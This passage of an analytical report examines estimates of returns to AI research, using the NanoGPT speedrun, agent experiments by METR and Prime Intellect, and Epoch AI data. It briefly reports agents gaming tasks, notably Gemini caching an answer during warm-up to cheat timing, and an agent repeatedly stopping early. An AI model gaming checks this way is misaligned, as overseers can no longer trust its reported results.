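The forecasts are fairly close for a modest amount of further work, but for a tenfold jump in effort, the case that matters for automated research, the highest is more than a thousand times the lowest. A 4,600-fold gain would mean training the model in less than a fiftieth of a second, so the cost per 1% has to rise at some point. METR also doubts that this cost would stay constant over a wider range.

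The data count against the lowest r, which implies that the hours needed for a 1% gain rose fivefold. So do the interviews, in which the three earliest of the six records took about 20 hours per 1% gain and the three latest took about 13. But six records are few, and the judge's estimates are too rough to rule out a doubling of the hours. Even with exact hours, it would be hard to distinguish a rise from 15 to 17 hours from no rise. The speedrun therefore sets no useful upper limit on r.

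A forecaster also can't settle the matter by counting all the research that came before. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) supposes for illustration that people have put 10,000 person-years into AI research, or about 20 million hours. Adding the contest's 1,320 hours to that total would give an r of more than 12,000. This number is meaningless because most of those 20 million hours had little to do with training a small model quickly, and because researchers elsewhere kept publishing useful ideas during the contest. If the field's total effort grew by half over the same period, and all of it counted, r would be about 2.

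The same problem produced the implausible 83% learning rate for milk. Cunningham and Shetty note that the usual cumulative power law assumes the technology was at a very low level when counting began. The speedrun violates this assumption, and so does any AI company that counts only its own research. A forecaster should try several starting totals and check whether the fitted cost per 1% rises about as fast as the actual cost did. If it does for more than one starting total, the forecast for a large jump in effort has to cover the results from all of those totals.

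Even a precise estimate of r would apply only to a very small model. Some of the contestants' tricks probably work only at this size, and the LSTM experiments in the previous section suggest that other improvements help large models most.

### Effort and the calendar in the contest

The record fell unevenly over time. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, and then fell by 20% in three months. A time trend fitted from January 2025 to April 2026 has training time falling by 5.5% a month, which would have cut it by nearly 30% by July 2025. Progress per estimated hour was much steadier.

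The way METR measured effort guarantees part of the experience curve's apparent success, because METR assigned hours only to records. If twenty people had worked through the spring of 2025 without beating the record, their effort would count as zero, and the curve would show a pause in research that never happened. Testing whether effort predicts progress better than the calendar does would require logs of failed attempts too.

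METR's hours are nearly a count of records, so the closest comparison may be with other sequences of records. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* studies world records in 25 categories of video-game speedruns, where players try to finish a game as fast as possible. The proportional improvement from each new record follows a power law in the number of earlier records. By contrast, METR finds that the average proportional improvement per record in the NanoGPT contest has held steady since January 2025.

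### Better researchers, scarcer ideas

In a factory, a falling cost per unit suggests that workers have become better at their jobs. A constant cost per 1% in the speedrun could mean either that contestants learned nothing and the problem stayed equally hard, or that they improved while the problem got harder. The accounts of the two contestants METR interviewed fit the second explanation. They had built better tools and developed better intuitions, but good ideas had become scarcer, and neither felt that finding an improvement had become faster overall.

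One of the two contestants spent about 70 hours on their first record, mostly learning the code and how to submit an entry. Their latest took about 10 minutes, though they called that unrepresentative. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. One contestant tried about 30 ideas over roughly three days of a Christmas break. The only one that worked, a new way for the model to relate words to each other, cut training time by 3.1%. This is close to the random search in Muth's model, except that the contestants also get better at searching. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and both spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their records.

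A fitted curve shows only the combined effect of contestants gaining skill and good ideas becoming scarcer. Suppose experience makes a contestant twice as fast while good ideas become half as common. The time needed for each 1% improvement stays the same for that person but doubles for an equally talented newcomer. A curve fitted to experienced people would then overestimate the progress of a company that adds a thousand newcomers, human or AI. It would underestimate that progress if the newcomers could start with everything the experienced contestants had learned.

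### What $10,000 of agent time bought

By April 2026, four speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a human. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but it rated most recent human contributions the same way. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded the four contributions, how much computing power they took or how closely people directed the agents.

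For its July study, METR therefore ran its own agents. Six models started from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds, and each ran for up to five days and spent up to $10,000. METR then retested their solutions many times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that keeps its best result will favor lucky runs. The gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared in the retests. The two newest, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, kept gains of about 1.5% and 1%, equivalent to one or two human records.

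METR summarises each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for the two oldest models. These figures depend heavily on the uncertain estimate of human hours. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would drop to $120 if people could gain 1% for $1,000 instead of $2,500, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

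A horizon exists only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. Cunningham and Shetty's model explains why they might. It compares research to picking apples, where an agent works quickly but can reach only the low ones. If s is the share of the remaining improvements within the agent's reach, then

improvements left = s × e^(−h×H − m×M) + (1 − s) × e^(−h×H)

where H and M are the amounts spent on humans and on agents, and h and m are the rates at which they find improvements per dollar. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high ones, which only people can reach.

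Suppose an agent can find improvements that cut training time by 1.5% in total, and that it finds half of the remaining improvements with each $1,000 spent. People cut training time by 1% for every $2,500 spent.

| Amount spent | Agent's gain | Human's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.75% | 0.4% |
| $2,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| $3,400 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| $10,000 | 1.5% | 4% |

The expenditure horizon here is $3,400, close to METR's result for Opus 4.8. But a sensible buyer would switch to people earlier, after about $1,400, when the next dollar buys the same improvement from either. By then the agent has gained 0.9%, which people would have charged about $2,300 to achieve, so it has saved around $900. By the end of the table, spending another $10,000 on the same agent would gain almost nothing.

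This is a serious problem for an experience curve that adds all effort into a single total. In the model, an agent's hours produce a lot of progress at first and later almost none, while human hours keep removing the same percentage of what remains. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that one agent can match one human, but two agents cannot match two humans. Each new generation of agents brings a one-time jump, and then progress returns to its human pace. A forecaster who measured labour uplift just after a release would mistake the jump for a lasting acceleration. The jumps could still add up to a lasting acceleration if new generations arrive quickly and each can reach much further than the last.

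The model ignores agents that help people work faster, and it assumes that human discoveries never put new improvements within an agent's reach. It also assumes a firm ceiling on an agent's gains, while METR found that the newer models' gains kept growing slowly as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, by roughly the same amount with each doubling. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks its setup was wasteful, though it doubts that cheaper runs would have changed the horizons much.

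The kind of improvement matters as well as its size. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's was good enough to include in the shared code. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", and such changes are less useful for training other models. One rejected change froze part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying where its training runs lost time.

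Agents may also already know improvements from later records. METR first started them from record 12, but dropped those runs after Claude Opus 4.7 proposed to apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. None of the models showed knowledge of records after 78, so their gains beyond that point were probably real discoveries. But record 78 already includes work by other agents, which leaves fewer easy improvements to find. An early starting point therefore overstates agents' ability, while a late one makes them look worse than they would on code that only people had improved. AI companies may also have trained their models on the contest, which would inflate the results.

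### Newer agents and longer runs

The models in METR's study were soon out of date. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect reported 153 runs by 18 models on another track of the contest. Contestants on this track can change only the optimizer and related settings, and they try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents had no internet access and started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The best human claim at the time was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run for each model, including these:

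| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. It saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week. Returns diminished, but there was no sign of the sudden stop that the apple-picking model predicts. Perhaps Fable 5 could find almost all of the improvements on this track.

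These are each model's best runs, so they make the models look better than a typical run would. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and, after a day, continued only the most promising one. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, so small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better.

According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The best ones ran better experiments and made better use of earlier results. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to old failures whenever the training method had changed, while weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run or because of a bug in their own code. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already explored. Kimi K3 removed two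 components that had produced its previous record, because a later change had made them useless.

An earlier experiment shows how much agents gain from other people's research. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs on the same track, with access to other contestants' work. Opus reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time, which was 2,990. GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, far better than its 3,234 in August. It had much more time and compute in May, but it could also build on new human methods. Both agents needed those methods to keep improving, and neither improved on its starting point when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new.

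Where to start counting therefore matters for agents too. Counting only the two agents' combined 14,000 chip-hours would credit them with progress that depended on human contestants. People also intervened around 100 times, mostly to check what an agent was doing, but sometimes to enforce the rules or get it working again. Opus repeatedly declared its work finished and stopped, once for two and a half hours, until somebody told it to continue.

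### Whether agents learn from their own research

When agents use earlier results well, it suggests that they learn from experience, but a better model might simply have better ideas from the start. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in an experiment with seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks. Near the middle of a run, they copied the agent's current solution. One agent continued from it with its memory and notes, while another started afresh from the same solution without the notes or the comments in the code. The researchers then compared the next solution each agent produced, scored from 0 to 1.

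Memory helped six of the seven models on average across the 32 tasks that allowed a comparison. The gain ranged from 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.15 for LongCat-2.0, one of the weaker models. The seventh, Kimi K2.7 Code, lost 0.01 on average, mainly because it sometimes submitted unfinished work. Memory still helped it on more tasks than it hurt. Agents with memory avoided dead ends and reused settings that had worked. Less often, memory led them to stick with a wrong conclusion or keep refining a mediocre solution.

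This is good evidence that agents learn within a task, but it covers only the next step, because an agent without memory can soon rediscover what it has lost. It also doesn't show whether agents learn fast enough to offset the growing scarcity of ideas, as the speedrun's human contestants seem to have done. Both agents kept the improved solution itself, which holds much of the experience from earlier work.

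Li and colleagues also tested whether experience carries over between tasks. Each model wrote down lessons from a task it had finished, then attempted other tasks with and without them. The change in average score ranged from a gain of 0.09 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 0.02 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about checking its work, and with them its complete failures fell from 13 in 57 attempts to none. Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a trick from the earlier task that only slowed down the new one. Gemini learned to cheat on a task that involved speeding up a calculation, by storing the answer during the warm-up and returning it once timing began.

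The speedrun's lack of new methods is typical of these tasks. Li and colleagues classed only three of the 252 best solutions as novel approaches. Agents could still improve AI software a great deal by combining known methods, but they would depend on others to keep supplying new ones.

The experiment is also relevant to how we add up the experience of many agents. Lessons that a model wrote for itself worked better than lessons from another model. GLM-5.2's lessons improved its own performance but did not help LongCat-2.0. A thousand agents that each start without notes may repeat many of the same failures, so their combined hours can overstate their experience. When a company replaces its agents with a new model, it keeps the improved code, but some of what the old agents learned may be of little use to the new ones.

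## Estimates of research returns for language models and other software

The NanoGPT contest gives no useful upper limit on r and covers only one very small model. Broader estimates for language models mostly rest on the doubling time of about 8 months mentioned in the first section. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho and colleagues (2024) calculated it by comparing 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their exact figure was 8.4 months, which means software efficiency grew about 2.7-fold each year.

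Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of data it trained on and its date, rather than retraining the old models. The formula assumes that software efficiency grows exponentially with time and is the same at every company on a given date. It is therefore a time trend and contains no information about research effort. Assuming equal efficiency across companies may also distort the result, because some companies have better methods than others and may also have more computation. Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, an objection that Epoch AI calls potentially devastating.

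Newer estimates are higher but no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, estimates a gain of about 6-fold a year with one method and 10-fold with another. Individual comparisons in the second method range from 2-fold to 400-fold. The data are too sparse to show whether the gain depends on how much computation a developer uses for training, and the answer has a large effect on estimates of r.

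### Returns in different fields

To get from progress to returns, a forecaster also needs a measure of effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and related work at Epoch AI provide estimates for several kinds of software, typically using the number of researchers in a field. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists their central values of r:

| Software | r |
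|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under given constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |

Chess has unusually good data because chess programs play each other and their ratings form a continuous record. Most other fields have only an average growth rate. Chess also has the lowest estimate of research returns, with a 95% range of about 0.5 to 1.1. For image recognition, the 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4.

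In their Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to modern AI. They also mention preliminary work at Epoch AI that suggests an r at least as high for language models. As a further check, they look at algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the US grew by around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. But r compares doublings, so the exact calculation is log(1.28)/log(1.07), which gives 3.6.

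Forethought is rightly very cautious about this figure. Most programmers do not try to invent better algorithms, so the number of programmers may be a poor guide to research effort. Nearly half of the types of algorithm hardly improved, so their r would be close to 0, even though the profession grew just as fast.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates for factors the estimates omit. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from post-training improvements and from running models faster, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4. Applying both adjustments in full to the image recognition estimate would give 5.6, which is above that range, so they evidently did not apply them mechanically.

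However, the historical data come from a period when researchers had ever more computation for experiments and could pick up easy improvements each time they reached a new scale. For a future with a fixed amount of hardware, Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2. These adjustments are judgements, and together they change r about as much as switching from one field to another.

### Calculating r for language models

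When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, the growth equation from earlier reduces to

r = doublings of efficiency per year / doublings of effort per year

Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI, collected growth rates for OpenAI since late 2022 that can go into this formula:

1. Language model software became about three times as efficient each year, which is 1.59 doublings.
2. OpenAI's spending on computation grew 3.7-fold a year, or 1.88 doublings, and its staff grew 2.3-fold, or 1.23 doublings.
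3. Computation made up about two thirds of research spending and staff the other third. Effort therefore grew by 2/3 × 1.88 + 1/3 × 1.23 = 1.66 doublings.
4. Dividing 1.59 by 1.66 gives an r of 0.96.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting published papers on language processing. Tadepalli reports that this gave an r of 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2, roughly double the estimate based on OpenAI's staff and computation. The count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that researchers first used in image recognition and later in language models. The OpenAI measure leaves out the academic research the company learned from. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI, including it would raise r.

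Other recent estimates of r are also close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives exactly 1. Tadepalli gets 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.5, from efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year and staff growth of 2.4-fold. Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by the cost of running a finished model to reach a fixed score on a science test, because the cost of running models determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. Tadepalli's measure of effort leaves out experiment computation, and using the growth of effort calculated above for OpenAI instead would lower Tadepalli's r to 0.8.

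The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. They could easily all be wrong in the same direction, because they draw on overlapping measurements of efficiency, including the one by Ho and colleagues, and on staff growth at the same few companies.

Efficiency growth is the most uncertain input. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year would raise r from 0.96 to 2.0 if effort grew as in the OpenAI calculation. The ends of its range, 2-fold and 50-fold, would give 0.6 and 3.4. Moving from threefold to tenfold would only about double r, because a tenfold gain contains about twice as many doublings as a threefold one, although Epoch AI writes that the change should increase r several-fold. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, compared with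 24% for learning all the other inputs.

### Improvements that work best at large scale

All these calculations assume that research effort produced the measured gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the sources of the roughly 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much computation each innovation saved.

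Most innovations improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older LSTM network, but the innovations together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. This casts some doubt on Forethought's first upward adjustment, which assumes that gains from different sources multiply. But the experiments covered only changes to training, not the later improvements that Forethought had in mind.

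The LSTM comparison described earlier, in which the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, comes from the same study. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, because developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. These two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

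Dividing 3,360 by 352 and 3.7 leaves a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. Tadepalli quotes a higher total from the same study, 6,930-fold, but the part that does not depend on scale is again about 2.6-fold. A 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is 9% a year. Combining that rate with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth would give an r of 0.1. This is too low an estimate of research returns because it excludes the gains from inventing the Transformer and compares efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 with staff growth since late 2022.

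*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar test on a model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale made training about 3.5 times as efficient when combined. Multi-query attention brought no gain in training. It saves memory, which matters a great deal in a large model but hardly at all in a small one. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to innovations that need large amounts of computation, but classified some innovations from published accounts instead of testing them at several scales.

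These experiments used much smaller models than the leading ones. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. They also left out improvements in training data, which they thought might have brought up to a threefold gain. Progress can be fast even at small scale. The NanoGPT contestants made a small model train 31 times faster in under two years, though part of that speedup came from code that used the chips more efficiently, which would not count as a reduction in computation in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

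### How scale and data can inflate r

Suppose a company invents a new type of network that is twice as efficient as the old one, and that this advantage doubles each time training computation grows tenfold. In each of the next two years, the company increases its training computation tenfold, its cumulative research effort doubles, and its researchers find other improvements that raise efficiency about 1.4-fold at any scale.

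| Year | Training computation | Advantage of the new network | Gain from later improvements | Efficiency compared with the old network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2× | 1× | 2× |
| 1 | 10 | 4× | 1.4× | 5.7× |
| 2 | 100 | 8× | 2× | 16× |

Efficiency has doubled three times in the two years since year 0, while effort has doubled twice, which gives an r of 1.5. But only one of the efficiency doublings came from the researchers' discoveries, and counting that one alone gives an r of 0.5. The other two came from using more computation to train a network the company already had. If AI then multiplied the company's research effort without adding chips, a forecast using an r of 1.5 would greatly overestimate progress.

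The result depends on what the company compares its models with. The new network's growing advantage appears only when it is compared with the old one. If the company uses the year-0 version of the new network as its baseline, it finds that efficiency doubles over the two years and correctly estimates r as 0.5.

Better data could have a similar effect. At tenfold a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI finds this hard to explain by model design alone, since the two models have fairly similar designs. Developers have also replaced raw web pages with filtered text and text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and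 error.

Epoch AI thinks data explains recent progress better than scale does, because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation. But some studies find very fast progress even when they try to exclude models trained on other models' output. Epoch AI is not convinced that either explanation fully accounts for the measured gains.

Progress from better data inflates r if the measure of effort leaves out the work of producing that data. Suppose efficiency quadruples while a company doubles its researchers and experiment computation. If effort excludes data work, r is 2. If data work makes up half of the company's spending and grew 8-fold, total effort grew by 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 2 doublings, and r is 1. The effect on automated research depends on who can produce the data. If AI systems can filter text and build good practice environments, automation will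 speed up this work too. If the company needs human experts, the supply of data may not keep up with the rest of its research.

### Davidson's reply

In November 2026, Davidson returned to the problem in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agreeing that improvements of this kind make r look too high but expecting the error to be small in AI companies' own measurements. The error would be large if a company discovered a method, increased its training computation a thousandfold and only then measured the gain. Davidson guesses that companies instead compare each new model with their methods from a few months or a year earlier.

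Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the true gain is 2.5-fold. Correcting the numerator lowers r by about a quarter.

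Frequent comparisons keep the error small because both sets of methods already include the older discoveries. Extra computation can inflate the measured benefit of only the newest discoveries, and computation has not grown much since the last comparison. In the earlier example, a yearly comparison would correctly show a gain of about 1.4-fold each year.

This is a good answer for companies that measure progress as Davidson supposes, but not for the public estimates. Those cover many years and compare models from different developers, so they could contain much more of the error. Correcting for training computation also doesn't show how many of the 2026 methods the company would have discovered with only its 2025 level of computation for experiments.

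Josephson thinks that researchers need large experiments to discover and confirm the most valuable methods. According to Josephson, Davidson responds that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though they run fewer experiments at the largest scale. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which would have been a lot of computation a few years ago. If Josephson is right, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could still find such methods, but more slowly than a simple estimate of r implies.

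Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to settle the question. Making the correction in the example requires knowing how much computation the old methods would need to reach various levels of performance, and the result of training with the new methods at the old scale. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the computation used to train models since 2024, efficiency gains at several scales, and a breakdown of research spending by staff, experiments and AI labour. A company could release some of these as totals or growth rates without describing its methods.

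### Using the equation outside its range

Even perfect historical data might not show what happens when AI automates research. The growth equation originally described whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill object that forecasters now apply it to automated research, where effort could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

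The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. With a λ of 0.4, the starting value in the GATE model, a millionfold increase in effort would immediately make progress 250 times as fast. With enough researchers, years of progress would take minutes. But much of the work has to happen in sequence. Trammell has proposed a version of the equation in which the current state of the software limits how much extra effort can achieve. This version seems more realistic, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

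Another problem is that AI may add labour without adding computation for experiments. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, computation accounts for two thirds of research effort. If AI multiplies only the remaining third, the effective returns fall to a third of r under one standard formula for combining labour and computation. The estimate of 1.9 falls to 0.6, and the estimate of 0.96 falls to 0.3. Labour would help even less if each additional researcher needed a fixed amount of computation. Whitfill and Wu's results suggest that labour can easily substitute for computation if experiments can stay the same size, but hardly at all if experiments have to grow along with the leading models.

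The equation also treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. Ho and Whitfill note that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little. Smarter AI could therefore contribute much more than a larger number of existing systems, but it could also be harder to produce than expected from efficiency figures. A curve fitted to past headcounts cannot show which effect is stronger.

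Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now teach forecasters more than further analysis of the same historical data. They suggest three kinds:

- Test algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much progress comes from each.
- Give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computation and compare how many improvements they find.
- Check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in larger ones.

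They acknowledge that a test at the scale of the leading models needs as much computation as training one, which few organisations can afford. Even with better data, the equation could still be wrong. One reader doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research and suggested studying what stops AI from automating research tasks, such as its difficulty in learning from few examples or continuing to learn on the job. That would help forecast when AI can take over the work, but not how much progress the additional work would bring.

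Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation. Since this is expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. Agents would make the experiment cheaper, but the results might not apply to people, who may keep finding improvements after agents stop. Managers would have to guess about conditions they have never worked under. A randomised experiment at moderate scale seems the most useful, because it would directly test whether more labour helps when computation stays fixed.

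### The estimates side by side

Most central estimates of research returns for AI software fall between about 1 and 2, but their inputs differ too much for an average to be meaningful. The ranges in brackets also account for uncertainty in different ways.

| Source and subject | r | Measure of effort | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.8 (0.5–1.1) | Research in the field | Chess may be a poor guide to modern AI |
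| Epoch AI, image recognition | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | Number of researchers | Takes no account of growing computation |
| Forethought, algorithms in general | About 4 | Programming jobs and degrees | Few of these people improve algorithms |
| Forethought, AI software | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware | Mainly number of researchers | Large adjustments based on judgement |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.9 (1.1–3.2) | Published papers | Misses ideas from other fields |
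| Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI | 0.96 | Staff and computation | Leaves out research elsewhere |
| Cunningham and colleagues, language models | 1 | Staff and computation | Leaves out the recent growth in AI labour |
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 (0.45–2.5) | Staff | Leaves out experiment computation and combines different periods |

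## Testing effort-based and time-based forecasts on AI's own record

The industrial databases contain almost no cases in which effort suddenly left its old path, but AI research now provides one. To compare the two rules fairly on AI's record, a forecaster has to meet four conditions:

1. Both forecasts start from the same cutoff date and use only earlier data.
2. Both predict the same measure of progress.
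3. Research effort grows at a different rate after the cutoff than before it. Otherwise Sahal's identity makes the two forecasts nearly the same.
4. Nothing else that affects progress changes at the same time, or the forecaster can measure its effect and subtract it.

Effort had clearly departed from its earlier trend by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents began to work more than its staff. Jungco reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) that these agents can handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because companies were also changing how they train models.

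### Eight curves and a break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the closest thing to an industrial hindcast for AI. It covers four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and results from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is time in years and the other letters are constants.

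| Curve | Formula | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b·t | Steady |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Can jump and change speed |
| Bent line | A line with at most one break | Can change speed once |
| Logarithmic | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up |
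| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Speeds up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The straight line is the time trend. If the ECI score or the logarithm of the time horizon rises by a steady amount each year, the underlying effective compute or task length grows by a steady percentage.

For ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and scored the curve's predictions for later models. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error in predictions for the next six months. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out individual data points changed which curve predicted best.

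Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted them best. Reasoning models started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so the study can't establish a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not been training models for WeirdML's unusual restrictions, but WeirdML also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

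The break counts against the time trend, but it doesn't support the experience curve either. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the agents of 2024 were too weak to add much research. The method changed instead. Developers used much more reinforcement learning and let models use more computation on each answer. In terms of Muth's search model, they had found a new population of techniques, and neither rule can predict such a discovery. The winning curve couldn't have predicted it either, because nobody could have drawn its second line before the first reasoning models came out.

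### A time trend that needed refitting

METR published the original plot of its time horizon, the best-known time trend in AI, in March 2025, when the long-run trend was one doubling about every seven months. That August, Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that recent doublings had been faster. By November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) was reporting one doubling every four months.

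| Period or source | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend (Greenblatt) | 210 days | 3.3× |
| 2024 (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9× |
| 2025, up to August (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5× |
| Newsroom America | 4 months | 8× |

If the 2025 pace held through the end of that year, horizons grew about 26-fold over 2024 and 2025. The long-run trend would have predicted 11-fold growth, so a forecast based on it would have been too low by a factor of 2.3 after two years. In Nagy and colleagues' industrial data, a typical error takes more than ten years to get that large.

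Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Progress was only somewhat faster than before.

A forecast from January 2026 shows how hard it is to choose which part of the record to extrapolate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the forecast started from the best horizon measured at the time, about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent progress might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

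Within weeks METR estimated that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra decided that the forecast was much too conservative. Taken literally, the estimates for the two models imply a doubling every two months. But the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the improvement over Opus 4.5 could have been almost nothing or thirteenfold. METR had too few very long tasks to measure a model this capable well, and it had often guessed how long people would need for them.

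Errors of this kind affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the trend's slope unchanged. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

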